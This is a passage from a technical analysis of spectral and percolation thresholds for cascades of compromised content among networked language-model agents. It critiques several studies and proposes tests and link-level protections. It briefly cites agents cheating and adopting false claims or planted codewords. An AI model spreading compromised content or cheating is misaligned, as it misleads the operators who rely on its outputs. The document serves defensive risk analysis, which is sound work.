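A single team of eight has λ_B = 6, and adding links never lowers λ_B, so the bound for the whole ring is at most 0.167. But content has to cross a series of single links to go round the ring. In a long ring, percolation at any p below 1 deletes many of those links and leaves only short stretches connected, so the threshold for spread through the whole system is 1.

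| p | Average number of compromised agents, out of 800 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 152 |
| 0.99 | 716 |

At p = 0.2, pλ_B is at least 1.2, and an average of 5.6 agents are compromised, 4.5 of them in the seed's own team. The eigenvalue correctly predicts the loss of a team, but not whether the compromise spreads to the other 99. At p = 0.99, most of this ring is lost, because with only 100 links between teams, very few fail to transmit the compromise. A ring of 10,000 teams would lose only about 2% at the same p.

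The localisation test described earlier would miss the problem because all the teams are identical, so the leading eigenvector has the same weight in each and looks evenly spread. An operator can instead count how many further teams each team spreads the content to. Content that enters a team by one link can leave only by the other, so whenever p is below 1, each team spreads it to fewer than one further team in that direction, on average.

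### Why clustering sometimes seems to lower the threshold

A result in Newman's paper appears to contradict this. In its example, agents have two neighbours on average, and the threshold falls as a larger share of the links belongs to triangles. Newman attributed the drop to the extra routes that triangles provide.

If all links are single and random, with a mean degree of 2, the threshold is 0.5. In the extreme case where all links belong to triangles and agents belong to one triangle on average, the mean degree is still 2, but the threshold is 0.403. Links now come in pairs, so the number of neighbours varies more from agent to agent, which alone would lower the threshold to 0.333, according to the calculation from degrees. The loops raise it to 0.403.

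Gleeson and colleagues made this objection and compared graphs with the same degrees. On graphs where every agent has the same number of neighbours, clustering raised the threshold in all three models they tried. It also did so on random graphs with Poisson degrees.

Equal degrees are not always enough for a fair comparison. In another example, half the agents have two neighbours and half have three, and each agent belongs to at most one triangle. The degrees alone imply a threshold of 0.625. If 90% of the agents with two neighbours belong to triangles, but only 10% of those with three do, the threshold falls to 0.534 because the agents with three neighbours are then linked mainly to one another.

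To separate the two effects, Gleeson and colleagues marked every link as belonging to a triangle or not, cut all the links, and rejoined the ends at random with others of the same kind. This destroys the triangles but keeps the pattern of who tends to be linked to whom. In the example, the threshold is 0.5335 for the rewired graph and 0.5344 for the clustered one, so the loops themselves raise it, though only slightly here. *Percolation in clustered networks* (2009) proves that in Newman's model, clustering raises the threshold and reduces the size of epidemics compared with unclustered networks that have the same degree correlations.

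These results are about triangles and fully linked groups. *Network processes on clique-networks with high average degree* (2021) notes that other clustered patterns can move the threshold either way relative to a locally tree-like model. An increase in the threshold may also help little in a graph with very large hubs. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) states that clustering shifts the threshold of scale-free networks but cannot keep it above zero as they grow.

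Reorganising agents into teams usually changes how many neighbours each agent has and which agents they are, as well as the clustering. The new system may have a lower threshold than the old one even though its loops waste more transmissions, so the operator has to recalculate the threshold.

### Simulated groups of code changes

Russo's simulations include graphs made of overlapping groups. All the code changes that modify the same file form a fully linked group, and a change that modifies several files belongs to several groups. The 2,160 simulation runs cover 68 combinations of graph type and size. Of these combinations, 35 use standard graph families to calibrate the method, and 33 use the file-sharing patterns of real pull requests.

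The table shows the graphs that match those patterns most directly. Both estimates are relative to the threshold calculated from degrees alone.

| Number of changes | Non-backtracking bound | Simulated transition | Bound as a share of the simulated transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.2% higher | 45.2% higher | 86% |
| 3,000 | 21.7% higher | 40.3% higher | 87% |
| 10,000 | 15.0% higher | 31.5% higher | 87% |
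| 30,000 | 9.6% higher | 21.1% higher | 91% |
| 100,000 | 4.8% higher | 14.3% higher | 92% |

On average, the bound was below the simulated transition in all 68 combinations, and it exceeded the transition in only the 17 individual runs mentioned earlier. The shares in the last column are also close to those for agents in two teams.

Still, the simulations do not show that clustering causes the gap. Russo lists it as one possible cause, along with the finite size of the graphs and errors in the simulation method. The method overestimated the threshold by 6.4% on one family of graphs with heavy-tailed degrees and a known threshold. The graphs also became denser as they grew, from 37 neighbours per change at the smallest size to 96 at the largest. Extrapolated to an infinite graph, the difference between the simulated transition and the degree-only threshold is 9.3%, 3.6% or −0.8%, depending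 on how many of the smaller sizes the calculation includes.

An operator should not use 21.1% as a correction factor. The graphs with 30,000 changes have 86 neighbours per change, compared with 2.6 in the real data, because the simulation links all changes that touch the same file, even if they belong to different repositories or were never open at the same time. Russo proposes a better test, which is to simulate spread on the real graphs and on rewired versions with the same degrees.

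### Matrices that exclude triangles

Lin and colleagues extend the non-backtracking matrix to exclude longer returns. Their matrix of order g has one row for each path of g links and excludes any step to an agent visited in the last g steps. Order 0 is the adjacency matrix and order 1 is B. Order 2 also excludes loops around a triangle, and each further order excludes loops one link longer.

They prove that the leading eigenvalue never rises as the order increases, so the estimated threshold never falls. They derive the second-order bound from heuristic equations, but counting paths also supports it, because every compromised agent lies at the end of a path that never visits an agent twice, and no order excludes such a path.

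For two teams of three, order 2 raises the bound from 0.333 to 0.366, and higher orders don't bring it any closer to the threshold of 0.403. Content can reach a teammate directly or through the third member, and neither route visits an agent twice, so the matrix still counts two compromises where there can be only one. For two teams of four, order 2 gives a bound of 0.215 and order 3 gives 0.218, but the threshold is 0.238.

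The improvement was small on most of the 42 real networks that Lin and colleagues tested. For a co-authorship network of 379 scientists, the bound rose from 0.115 to 0.129, while the simulated threshold was 0.386. The improvement was largest on very sparse graphs whose only common loops were triangles. For one computer-generated graph of this kind, the bound rose from 0.495 to 0.778, and the simulated threshold was 0.901.

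The matrices also become large. If 50 agents all talk to one another, B has 2,450 rows and the second-order matrix has 117,600. Lin and colleagues found a smaller matrix with the same leading eigenvalue as the second-order matrix. It has four times as many rows as B, or 9,800 here.

Very high orders give unreliable estimates on finite graphs. On a network of 50 nodes, orders 4 and 5 gave estimates slightly above the simulated transition. Once the order reaches one less than the length of the longest loop, the eigenvalue is 0 and the bound is infinite, as it is for a star graph.

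### A correction that can overshoot

Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Beyond the locally tree-like approximation for percolation on real networks*, remove triangles more strictly. In their matrix, content can go from i to j and then to k only if i and k are not linked. If i and k are linked, Radicchi and Castellano assume that the content went from i to k directly.

This is right for site percolation, where each agent either accepts the content from everyone or from no one, so if k accepts it from j, it would also have accepted it from i. Radicchi and Castellano show that their estimate is then a lower bound on the threshold and at least as high as 1/λ_B. For the co-authorship network above, their estimate is 0.444, compared with 0.115 from the non-backtracking matrix and 0.630 from simulations of site percolation.

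If links succeed or fail independently, the same assumption is wrong, because the attempt from i to k may fail while the attempts from i to j and from j to k succeed. The matrix leaves out the route through j and so underestimates the spread. For two teams of three, it gives a threshold of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.403. An operator with p = 0.45 would conclude that the system is safe when a large cascade is possible.

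For independent links, Radicchi and Castellano therefore propose a different equation, which counts the route through j but multiplies it by 1 − p, the chance that the direct link fails. It gives a threshold of 0.382 for two teams of three. But on 98 real networks it was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary non-backtracking bound. Solving it takes several rounds of computation because p appears in it twice. Radicchi and Castellano also see severe difficulties in extending the approach systematically to loops of more than three links.

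### Message passing that includes the loops

Cantwell and Newman (2019), in *Message passing on networks with loops*, keep the short loops and calculate exactly what happens inside them. They define a neighbourhood around each agent that contains its own links and every path of up to r links between its neighbours. Inside the neighbourhood, they average over all the ways percolation could keep or delete the links. They treat the agents in the neighbourhood as leading to separate parts of the graph beyond it, as in ordinary message passing.

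With r = 0, this is the method of Karrer and colleagues. With r = 1, the neighbourhood also includes direct links between an agent's neighbours. For the two-team graphs, that covers every link in both of the agent's teams, so the method gives the correct thresholds of 0.403 and 0.238. In general, the method is exact if the graph has no primitive cycle (roughly, a loop that shorter loops do not already account for) of more than r + 2 links. On other graphs, its estimate may be too high or too low.

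The amount of computation depends on the size of the neighbourhood. An agent in two teams of four has 12 links in its neighbourhood and 4,096 possible patterns of kept and deleted links. An agent in two teams of eight has 56 links and about 7 × 10¹⁶ patterns, which is too many to go through, so the calculation has to use a sample. Cantwell and Newman needed only eight samples per node on two real networks of more than 10,000 nodes each. With r = 2, their results for the size of the giant component and the average size of the small components agreed closely with simulations.

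The running time grows roughly as n log n for a sparse graph of n agents, about the same as simulating percolation once, but a single calculation gives the average over all outcomes. In a team where everyone talks to everyone, the neighbourhood is the whole team, so the method has no advantage over direct simulation.

| Method | Two teams of three | Two teams of four | What it guarantees for independent links |
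|---|---|---|---|
| 1/λ_B | 0.333 | 0.200 | Lower bound on large sparse graphs |
| Second-order matrix | 0.366 | 0.215 | Lower bound, by a heuristic derivation |
| Radicchi and Castellano, matrix for site percolation | 0.500 | 0.333 | None, and too high here |
| Radicchi and Castellano, equation for links | 0.382 | 0.219 | An approximation |
| Cantwell and Newman, r = 1 | 0.403 | 0.238 | Exact on these graphs |

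### When adoption needs several neighbours

Everything so far assumes that each exposure is an independent chance. Under a threshold response, the same loops help the content spread.

Under the earlier rule, an agent adopts the content if and only if at least two of its neighbours have. In a random graph, two compromised neighbours of one agent rarely have another neighbour in common, so they seldom compromise anyone else together. In a fully linked team, any two members are both neighbours of every other member, so once two are compromised, the rest follow.

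In a large random graph where every agent has six neighbours, nearly all agents end up compromised once about 2.9% of them are seeds. If each agent instead belongs to two teams of four, it still has six neighbours, but the same calculation, done team by team, gives a tipping point of about 1.6%. With 10,000 agents and 200 random seeds, the random graph ends with about 300 compromised agents and the teams with nearly 10,000. Under independent transmission, by contrast, the teams were safer, with a threshold of 0.238 instead of 0.200.

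A single seed cannot spread in either graph under this rule, so R is 0 in both and does not show the difference between them. Experiments with language models have not settled which effect is stronger. Vaid's clustered networks had a cheating rate of 26% and the random ones 34%, but the comparison had little statistical power.

If the teams in the ring above have only single links between them, content that needs two compromised neighbours spreads through one team and stops. If each team instead shares two agents with the next, two seeds in one team are enough to compromise the whole ring, however long it is, because each compromised team gives the next one two compromised members. Under independent transmission, content still could not spread through a long ring at any p below 1, because at some point all the links that carry it forward would fail.

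### A shared chat as one group

A fully linked team with 28 two-way links is often a poor model of a chat that eight agents read, because one post reaches all the readers at once.

Suppose each agent belongs to two eight-agent chats, and chats are otherwise joined at random. A compromised agent posts the harmful content with probability a, and each reader then accepts it with probability b. A reader that rejects the content still rejects it when another member of the chat repeats it. The probability of transmission from one agent to another is p = ab, as for the all-or-none senders earlier.

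A compromised agent compromises 7p others in a chat on average, and each of them belongs to one other chat. R is therefore 7p, and the threshold is 1/7, or 0.143. With independent links between all pairs, the threshold would be 0.086 and the bound 0.077. At p = 0.1, the pairwise graph gives pλ_B = 1.3, although R for the chats is only 0.7. Correlation among readers changes the threshold in a chat, though not in a locally tree-like graph, because once a post has gone out, later posts from the same chat compromise no one new.

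*Properties of highly clustered networks* describes a suitable graph, with one kind of node for individuals and another for the groups they belong to. For agents, we can give each link from an agent to a chat the weight a, and each link from a chat to an agent the weight b. A non-backtracking walk never immediately returns to the chat it came from. This is correct because that chat already has the content. The leading eigenvalue of the link-to-link matrix J is the square root of 7ab, since each transmission now takes two steps, and it reaches 1 at the same threshold as before. This works only if chats overlap in a network with loops. A single chat is still a star, with an eigenvalue of 0, so the operator has to calculate the reach within it directly.

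Tracking groups also matters when agents have a threshold response. An agent might accept a claim after two colleagues endorse it in the same conversation, but ignore one endorsement in each of two separate chats. The pairwise response function f(m,k) gives the same value in both cases because m is 2 in each. A group model can count the compromised members of each chat separately and can also represent a warning that every reader sees.

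The operator may not need to estimate p. In a test copy of a chat, the operator can compromise one member, let the agents work, and count how many others adopt the content. If the average count is the same in every chat and chats are joined at random, R is that average multiplied by the average number of other chats that a newly compromised agent belongs to.

That average must give more weight to agents in many chats, since content is more likely to reach them. If half the agents belong to one chat and half to three, agents belong to two chats on average, but an agent reached through a chat belongs to an average of 1.5 other chats. A large cascade becomes possible once each compromised member leads, on average, to the compromise of more than 0.67 others in its chat.

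## How well have spectral criteria predicted cascades among language-model agents?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the non-backtracking bound on live agents that exchange messages. Baumann and Starnini came closest to a successful prediction, using measured responses, but their agents received counts of contacts instead of messages.

Several studies from 2026 apply other matrix criteria to working teams of agents. For example, in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) tried to predict from a team's graph how errors would build up in its work. The table shows which matrix each study used.

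| Study | Matrix | Agents per team | What the study tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Adjacency matrix | 3 to 5 | A codeword or a false claim |
| Niu and colleagues | Adjacency matrix weighted by exposure and adoption | 6 | A false report |
| Parks and Alharthi | Adjacency matrix with rows scaled to sum to 1, then added up over walks of every length | 4 to 12 | Numerical errors |
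| Liu | Measured influence of each agent on each other agent, with ones on the diagonal | 3 | Preferred styles of reasoning |
| *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* | Chances that one agent adopts another's claims | 6 | Unsupported claims |

All of these matrices allow a step straight back to the previous agent, so even a perfect result would support a criterion based on λ_A or some other eigenvalue, not λ_B. In a team of five agents that all talk to one another, λ_A is 4 and λ_B is 3.

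### Curves fitted to five rounds

Xie and colleagues calibrated their model on teams of five agents, running 20 trials with each of four layouts. In each trial, they planted a random codeword at one agent, let the team interact for five rounds, and counted an agent as compromised once its output contained the exact codeword. This measures repetition, and getting an agent to repeat a codeword is easier than getting it to adopt a claim.

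Under their criterion, a small error grows at first if pλ_A exceeds δ, the chance that a compromised agent recovers in a given round. The values of λ_A in the table follow from the layouts.

| Layout | λ_A | Fitted p | Fitted δ | Agents compromised at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised: a hub and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layered: a one-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
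| Layered with lateral links: the chain plus some links back | 0 to 1.73, depending on which links the random draw added | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised: every agent linked to all the others | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The criterion fails on the one-way chain. It predicts no growth because pλ_A is 0, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents, for the reason described earlier for pipelines. The criterion also failed in a separate experiment with a false claim in teams of four. Two of the software frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, MetaGPT and LangChain, pass work strictly forward, so λ_A is 0 for both. On average, 100% of the agents in MetaGPT and 89% in LangChain ended up compromised.

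The layouts with loops barely test the criterion. For the decentralised team, δ = 0.025 and λ_A = 4 put the threshold at p = 0.006. The fitted p is about sixty times higher, so the experiment can't show whether the threshold is in the right place.

The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, with a typical error of 3 to 7 percentage points. But Xie and colleagues chose p and δ by searching a grid of values for the pair that best matched the data. They had four points to fit for each layout, and they measured the model's accuracy on those same points. Many models with two adjustable numbers could follow a curve that rises and then levels off. Testing the model's predictions would require fixing p and δ using other data before comparing the curve with the team's behaviour.

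The fit also starts all five agents at the average share compromised after the first round. The model therefore does not account for which agent was the seed, although the seed's position matters a great deal in a star or a chain.

### Why p does not carry over to another graph

The fitted p falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the fully linked team. With one try per link, content would reach the end of the four-link chain 72% of the time if p were 0.92 and 2% if p were 0.37. An operator who measured p in the fully linked team and reused it for the chain would expect almost no spread to the last agent.

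One possible explanation is that adoption depends mainly on whether the codeword appears in an agent's context at all, and much less on how many copies there are. At p = 0.37, an agent with four compromised neighbours adopts the codeword with probability 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84% per round, not far below the 92% for an agent in the chain with one compromised neighbour. A model that treats each neighbour as an independent chance of adoption would therefore fit the fully linked team only with a low p per link. The response would then be saturating, as it was among coding agents.

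The value of p also depends on the software. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of attacks on six frameworks, p was 0.22 and 0.47 for the two that use a star, and 0.59 and 0.985 for the two that use a chain. The typical error across the six fits was also much larger, at about 17 percentage points. So an operator has to measure p in the system they are assessing, with its own layout and software.

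Xie and colleagues also tested a filter that checks claims before delivering a message. The table shows their fits for teams of four.

| Team | Filter | p | δ | pλ_A − δ | Agents compromised at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (LangGraph) | None | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 80% |
| Star (LangGraph) | Light | 0.07 | 0 | 0.12 | 18% |
| Star (LangGraph) | Strict | 0.04 | 0 | 0.07 | 4% |
| Fully linked (AutoGen) | None | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 76% |
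| Fully linked (AutoGen) | Light | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 17% |
| Fully linked (AutoGen) | Strict | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 8% |

The margin pλ_A − δ is positive in all six rows, so the criterion predicts early growth in every team, including the one where only 4% of agents were compromised. With δ = 0, the fitted model predicts that every agent would eventually be compromised, but the runs ended long before that. The margin shrinks when the filter is on, so it is useful for comparing versions of one system, but it does not capture every difference. In the fully linked team, the light and strict filters have the same margin but different results. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

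### Six agents that followed a displayed score

The grok-4.3 experiment by Niu and colleagues appears to give much stronger support. Over 36 invented tasks, the seed compromised an average of 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 neighbours when each agent had two, four and five neighbours, respectively. If every agent has k neighbours, λ_A is k, so with p = 1/3 these averages equal pλ_A exactly.

However, we can work out all three numbers without running the model. The model always followed the displayed reliability scores, which led only two of the six agents to accept the false claim. Niu and colleagues rotated the scores so that, for every choice of seed, each score appeared equally often at every position. Any given neighbour of the seed was therefore one of the two persuadable agents in exactly a third of the tasks, whatever the graph.

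The same arithmetic explains why the final reach levelled off as the graphs became denser. In the 12 tasks that continued to the end, the claim reached 20% of the other five agents in the ring and 33% in each of the two denser graphs. The two persuadable agents are neighbours when the agents are arranged in the order in which the paper lists their scores. In the ring, the claim reaches them only if the seed is one of them or next to one. With four neighbours per agent, the claim always reaches both, so adding a fifth neighbour does not increase its reach.

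In these full cascades, p was correct but attempts were not independent. With p = 1/3 on each link, percolation on the fully linked graph predicts that 3.4 of the other five agents become compromised on average. The actual average was 1.67, about half that, because an agent that rejected the claim from one neighbour would have rejected it from all of them. The criterion still predicted the first step exactly.

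The first step also can't show whether λ_A or λ_B is the better choice, because a seed has no previous agent to exclude and so has k neighbours to compromise under either calculation. The two differ only from the second step onwards, when one of the k links leads back to the previous agent. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how readily errors spread on their own.

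### Errors that accumulate without spreading

Parks and Alharthi had teams of agents running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, update a record twelve times according to fixed rules. The record contained a number, a letter and a level. They ran 100 trials with each of three layouts. In the chain, a different agent made each update. In the star, four agents proposed each update and a judge decided. In the mesh, four agents made proposals, read one another's, revised their own and voted.

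Their matrix starts from P, the adjacency matrix with each row scaled to sum to 1. It then adds up walks of every length, counting each further link at 90% of the one before:

M = I + 0.9P + 0.9²P² + … = (I − 0.9P)⁻¹.

The hypothesis was that cumulative error would be larger when the leading eigenvalue of M was larger. Cumulative error is the distance between the number and its correct value, summed over the twelve updates.

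| Layout | Leading eigenvalue of M | Average cumulative error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 |

The chain had the smallest eigenvalue and the largest error. Parks and Alharthi report a rank correlation of −1.00, a perfectly reversed order, but the correlation is −0.87 if we count the tie between mesh and star.

The mesh and the star tie because of how the matrix is scaled. If every agent has at least one outgoing link, scaling the rows fixes the leading eigenvalue of P at 1, so that of M is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 however dense the graph is. A fixed sender budget has the same effect. A chain has no loops, so the eigenvalue of P is 0 and that of M is 1. The measure could therefore separate the chain from the other two layouts.

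Their explanation for the reversed order is that every agent made a small new error at each update, rather than errors spreading from a seed. If each update adds an independent random error of typical size σ, the error after t updates is about σ√t, because some of the errors cancel. The total over T updates is then proportional to σT^(3/2). In the star and the mesh, the team combines four answers at each update. Averaging k independent answers divides σ by √k, so with k = 4, the chain should have twice the cumulative error of the other two. It had 1.77 times as much as the star and 1.69 times as much as the mesh, roughly 1.5 and 2 standard errors below the prediction.

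This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A trial took about 12 model calls in the chain, 60 in the star and 96 in the mesh, so the teams with lower error also made more calls. The judge and the second round of discussion may have corrected mistakes rather than only averaging them. Agents built on the same model should also share some errors, which would make averaging less effective.

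Parks and Alharthi propose a corrected measure, the eigenvalue of M multiplied by a factor for averaging, and state that it ranks the layouts correctly. But with their published values, the measure is 1 for the chain and at least 5 for the other two layouts, so it still wrongly ranks the chain as safest. Only the averaging factor on its own gives the right order.

If new errors keep arising everywhere, the response has a base rate b above zero, as it did among Vaid's coding agents. An eigenvalue describes what happens to an error after it arises, not how many arise, so a chain that passes every error on without enlarging it can still end with the largest total. The reversed order is therefore a reason to be wary of using an eigenvalue to predict overall accuracy, but it gives little evidence about whether content from one compromised agent would spread.

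It would be weak evidence in any case, because there are only three layouts. Three items can come in six orders, so a measure unrelated to the outcome has a one in three chance of ranking them perfectly or in exact reverse. Parks and Alharthi tested three measures. If all three were unrelated to the outcomes and to one another, there would be a 70% chance of at least one such ranking. The order of the outcomes is also only partly clear. The chain's error is clearly the largest, but the mesh and the star differ by 57, with a standard error of about 135.

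In another test, which was closer to seeding a fault, they added 15 to the number and measured how much the final value changed. The average change was 238 in the chain, 247 in the mesh and 444 in the star. The condition number of M, which measures how strongly a matrix can magnify a small change in its input, ranked the layouts in the same order. Again only one difference is clear, here between the star and the other two, because the chain and the mesh differ by only about 10, with a standard error of about 28.

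### When an eigenvalue above 1 is nearly automatic

The ones on the diagonal of Liu's matrix add exactly 1 to its leading eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue exceeds 1 whenever all the agents influence one another. If each of the three agents had an influence of only 0.001 on each of the others, the eigenvalue would be 1.002, which is above the study's threshold for a cascade. Liu acknowledges that the criterion is nearly tautological for a fully linked group.

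The model of Xie and colleagues has the same property when agents never lose what they have adopted (δ = 0). Its early growth follows the matrix (1 − δ)I + pA, which then has ones on the diagonal, so any influence between agents makes the total grow. A useful threshold has to compare how strongly agents influence each other with how quickly they lose what they have adopted.

| Group | Eigenvalue with ones on the diagonal | Eigenvalue without them |
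|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| Three different models | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Coin flips in place of judgements | about 1.19 | about 0.19 |

(The first figure is an average over four repetitions. The comparison between 1.30 and 1.50 mentioned earlier is ambiguous, because Liu's introduction attributes it to agents on one model and the detailed description to three different models.)

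Liu recommends that future work remove the ones and keep the threshold at 1. None of these groups would cascade by that standard, including the fully linked groups that the study classifies as cascading.

The coin flips also raise doubts about the measured influences. An agent's preferences drift whenever it wins or loses a comparison, even if the winner is random. The average influence among the three different models was 0.149, slightly below the 0.169 for coin flips. Among the copies of one model it was 0.202, compared with 0.134 in another coin-flip run, but the difference was not statistically significant with six pairs in each group.

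Liu tested the prediction by fully linking all three copies and letting them judge one another for 20 rounds. The entropy of each agent's preferences, a measure of their diversity, fell by 0.9% to 1.6%. But the agents had started with equal preferences for all five styles, where entropy is highest, so any change in those preferences would have lowered it.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* derives a threshold from the leading eigenvalue of its matrix, but the R it reports is the average of the matrix's row sums. The two can fall on opposite sides of 1. For example, if a hub has two-way links to five other agents and p is 0.5, the average row sum is 0.83 and the leading eigenvalue, pλ_A, is 1.12.

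The next table compares the reported R with the growth in errors, which is the error rate in the last of five rounds divided by the rate in the first. The defence combines checking claims, trusting unreliable agents less and isolating the worst ones.

| Graph of six agents | R, no defence | Growth, no defence | R, with defence | Growth, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
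| All linked | 1.13 | 1.37 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| Scale-free | 1.21 | 1.45 | 0.92 | 1.12 |

Higher values of R go with more growth, with one exception, so R seems useful for ranking cases. The threshold of 1 is less useful, since errors grew in three of the four cases where R was below 1. That growth could come from new errors, which the study's equation adds in every round. R and the growth describe the same experimental conditions, so the table shows a correlation, not a prediction made in advance.

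### An experiment that would test the bound

A proper test would measure p on separate data, use it to predict where the transition lies, and then change the graph while keeping everything else the same. It should use graphs on which the competing criteria disagree. Two suitable graphs, compared earlier, are a random graph where every agent has four neighbours and a graph where every agent belongs to two teams of three. Both have λ_A = 4 and λ_B = 3, but their true thresholds are 0.333 and 0.403, respectively.

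The table gives the coin-flip model's predictions for large groups with one random seed. A percentage is the share of agents that a large cascade reaches. Where no large cascade is possible, the table gives the average number of compromised agents.

| p | pλ_A | pλ_B | Random graph | Teams of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 13 agents | 6 agents |
| 0.37 | 1.48 | 1.11 | 35% | 22 agents |
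| 0.45 | 1.80 | 1.35 | 74% | 49% |

At p = 0.30, a criterion based on λ_A predicts a cascade, but the non-backtracking bound rules one out. At p = 0.37, the loops should have a visible effect, because a cascade is possible in the random graph but not in the teams.

The experimenter would first estimate p from agents that read four neighbours, one of them compromised, because p can depend on what else is in an agent's context. About 900 trials at p = 0.30 would give a standard error of 0.015, small enough to tell 0.30 from 0.333. The trials should use many pieces of content, and the final runs should use new pieces of the same kind. If some pieces compromise nearly every agent and others compromise none, the experimenter should make a separate prediction for each group.

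An experimenter can't set a language model's p directly, but can lower it by delivering only a random fraction of the messages. If p is 0.6 when every message is delivered, delivering half of them lowers it to 0.3. Random delivery also makes the attempts more independent than usual, which favours the theory. Some runs should therefore use content whose p is already in the right range when every message is delivered.

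The transition will be gradual in any finite group. In simulations of 32 agents by Niu and colleagues, the chance of an outbreak rose only from 5% to 20% as their factor increased from 0.64 to 1.2. The experimenter should therefore run each case at two sizes, say 500 and 2,000 agents. From the smaller group to the larger, the average number of compromised agents should stay about the same below the threshold and roughly quadruple above it. If each link gets one try, 30 runs of every case at both sizes would need under a million model calls, fewer than Baumann and Starnini used for a single post.

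Runs without a seed would show how often agents produce the content on their own. The experimenter should measure p again during the final runs. If p differs between the two graphs, as the fits by Xie and colleagues suggest it might, the theory could still be right for each graph, but an operator could not use it to compare designs before building them. If p stays the same and the cascades still differ from the table, the likely cause is that attempts succeed or fail together. The logs should then show whether the failures cluster by sender, receiver or piece of content.

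Large cascades at p = 0.30 that grow with the size of the group would be evidence against using the bound for agents. An absence of large cascades in the teams at p = 0.37 would be consistent with the bound, because 1/λ_B is only a lower limit on the threshold.

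## Which agents and links does the eigenvalue single out for protection?

When R is above 1 or too close to it, an operator has to decide where to add checks and which links to remove. The leading eigenvalue's eigenvectors show how much each link contributes to R. They rank links by their role in long chains of transmission, so they can miss an agent that does all its damage in one step.

### How much each link contributes to R

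The link-to-link matrix J has a right and a left eigenvector for its leading eigenvalue λ, which is R. The right eigenvector v satisfies Jv = λv, and its entries measure how much spread can follow each link. The left eigenvector u satisfies uJ = λu, and its entries measure how much spread arrives over each link.

Suppose a small change ΔJ in the matrix changes λ by Δλ and v by Δv. Then

(J + ΔJ)(v + Δv) = (λ + Δλ)(v + Δv).

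If we multiply both sides by u from the left, the terms uJΔv and λuΔv cancel. Dropping products of two small changes leaves

Δλ = uΔJv / (u·v).

When a check cuts one link's p by a fraction δ, that link's column in J shrinks by the same fraction, and R falls by a fraction equal to δ times the link's share. A link's share is its left value times its right value, divided by the sum of these products over all links, so the shares add up to 100%. *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links* (Restrepo, Ott and Hunt, 2006) derives this formula for the adjacency matrix.

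The table applies this to the earlier team of planner, coder, tester and reviewer, where R is 0.70.

| Link | p | Left value | Right value | Share of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer → planner | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Planner → coder, and planner → tester | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 15% each |
| Coder → reviewer, and tester → reviewer | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 15% each |
| Coder → tester, and tester → coder | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 5% each |

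The link from reviewer to planner ranks first because every loop passes through it, even though the planner's own links have a higher p. An agent's share is the sum of the shares of the links that enter it, which gives 30% each for the planner and the reviewer and 20% each for the coder and the tester. Ranking by degree would reverse this order, because the coder and the tester each have four one-way links, while the planner and the reviewer each have three. Removing the coder lowers R to 0.49, while removing the planner or the reviewer lowers it to 0.

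Restrepo and colleagues found a much larger mismatch between how well connected nodes were and how much they affected the eigenvalue in a university's email network, where many poorly connected nodes had far more effect than some of the best-connected ones.

The shares are accurate only for small changes. Halving p on the link from reviewer to planner should lower R by 15%, to 0.59, but R falls to 0.57. Deleting the link should lower R to 0.49, but R falls to 0 because no loop remains. *Dynamical importance and network perturbations* (2024) gives two conditions for the approximation: every node can reach every other, and the change hardly affects the eigenvalue and its eigenvectors. In a small team, an operator can instead recompute R for each proposed change.

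Even a correct R can be misleading here. Deleting that link reduces the expected number of compromised agents from 2.2 to 1 when the compromise starts at the reviewer. When it starts at the planner, the expected number stays at 2.8 out of four, because the planner's content spreads without using that link.

### Rankings from network science

When all links are two-way and have the same p, the right eigenvector of B is enough to score the links. *Node Immunization with Non-backtracking Eigenvalues* (Torres, Chan and colleagues, 2020) proves that the left eigenvector is the right eigenvector with every link reversed. The score of a link between i and j is then the product of the right eigenvector's values for i→j and j→i.

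Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality and universality in network dismantling*, also rank links by the left and right eigenvectors of B. They delete the top link, recompute the scores and repeat. Only links in the 2-core score above zero, so the procedure ends with a forest, a graph without loops. The 2-core is what remains after repeatedly removing agents that have just one link. In their random graphs, the giant component disappeared abruptly, at the same point as the largest 2-core. An operator who stops deleting links halfway may therefore see little improvement if p is close to 1.

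Torres and colleagues estimate how far λ_B falls when an agent is removed. If v_i is the total value of the links into neighbour i, calculated without the agent and suitably scaled, the fall is approximately

[(sum of v_i)² − sum of v_i²] / λ_B².

The bracket sums v_i × v_j over all pairs of different neighbours, because removing the agent destroys the walks that enter it from one neighbour and exit to another. A faster version, called X-degree, replaces v_i with the neighbour's number of links minus one.

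On generated graphs of 100,000 nodes, these measures were only slightly better than degree. Removing 1% of nodes by these measures lowered λ_B by 62.9% on scale-free graphs and 1.6% on small-world graphs, compared with 62.8% and 1.4% by degree. The difference was much larger on Sydney's road network, where removing 100 intersections by X-degree lowered λ_B by 9.5%, while removing 100 by degree left it unchanged.

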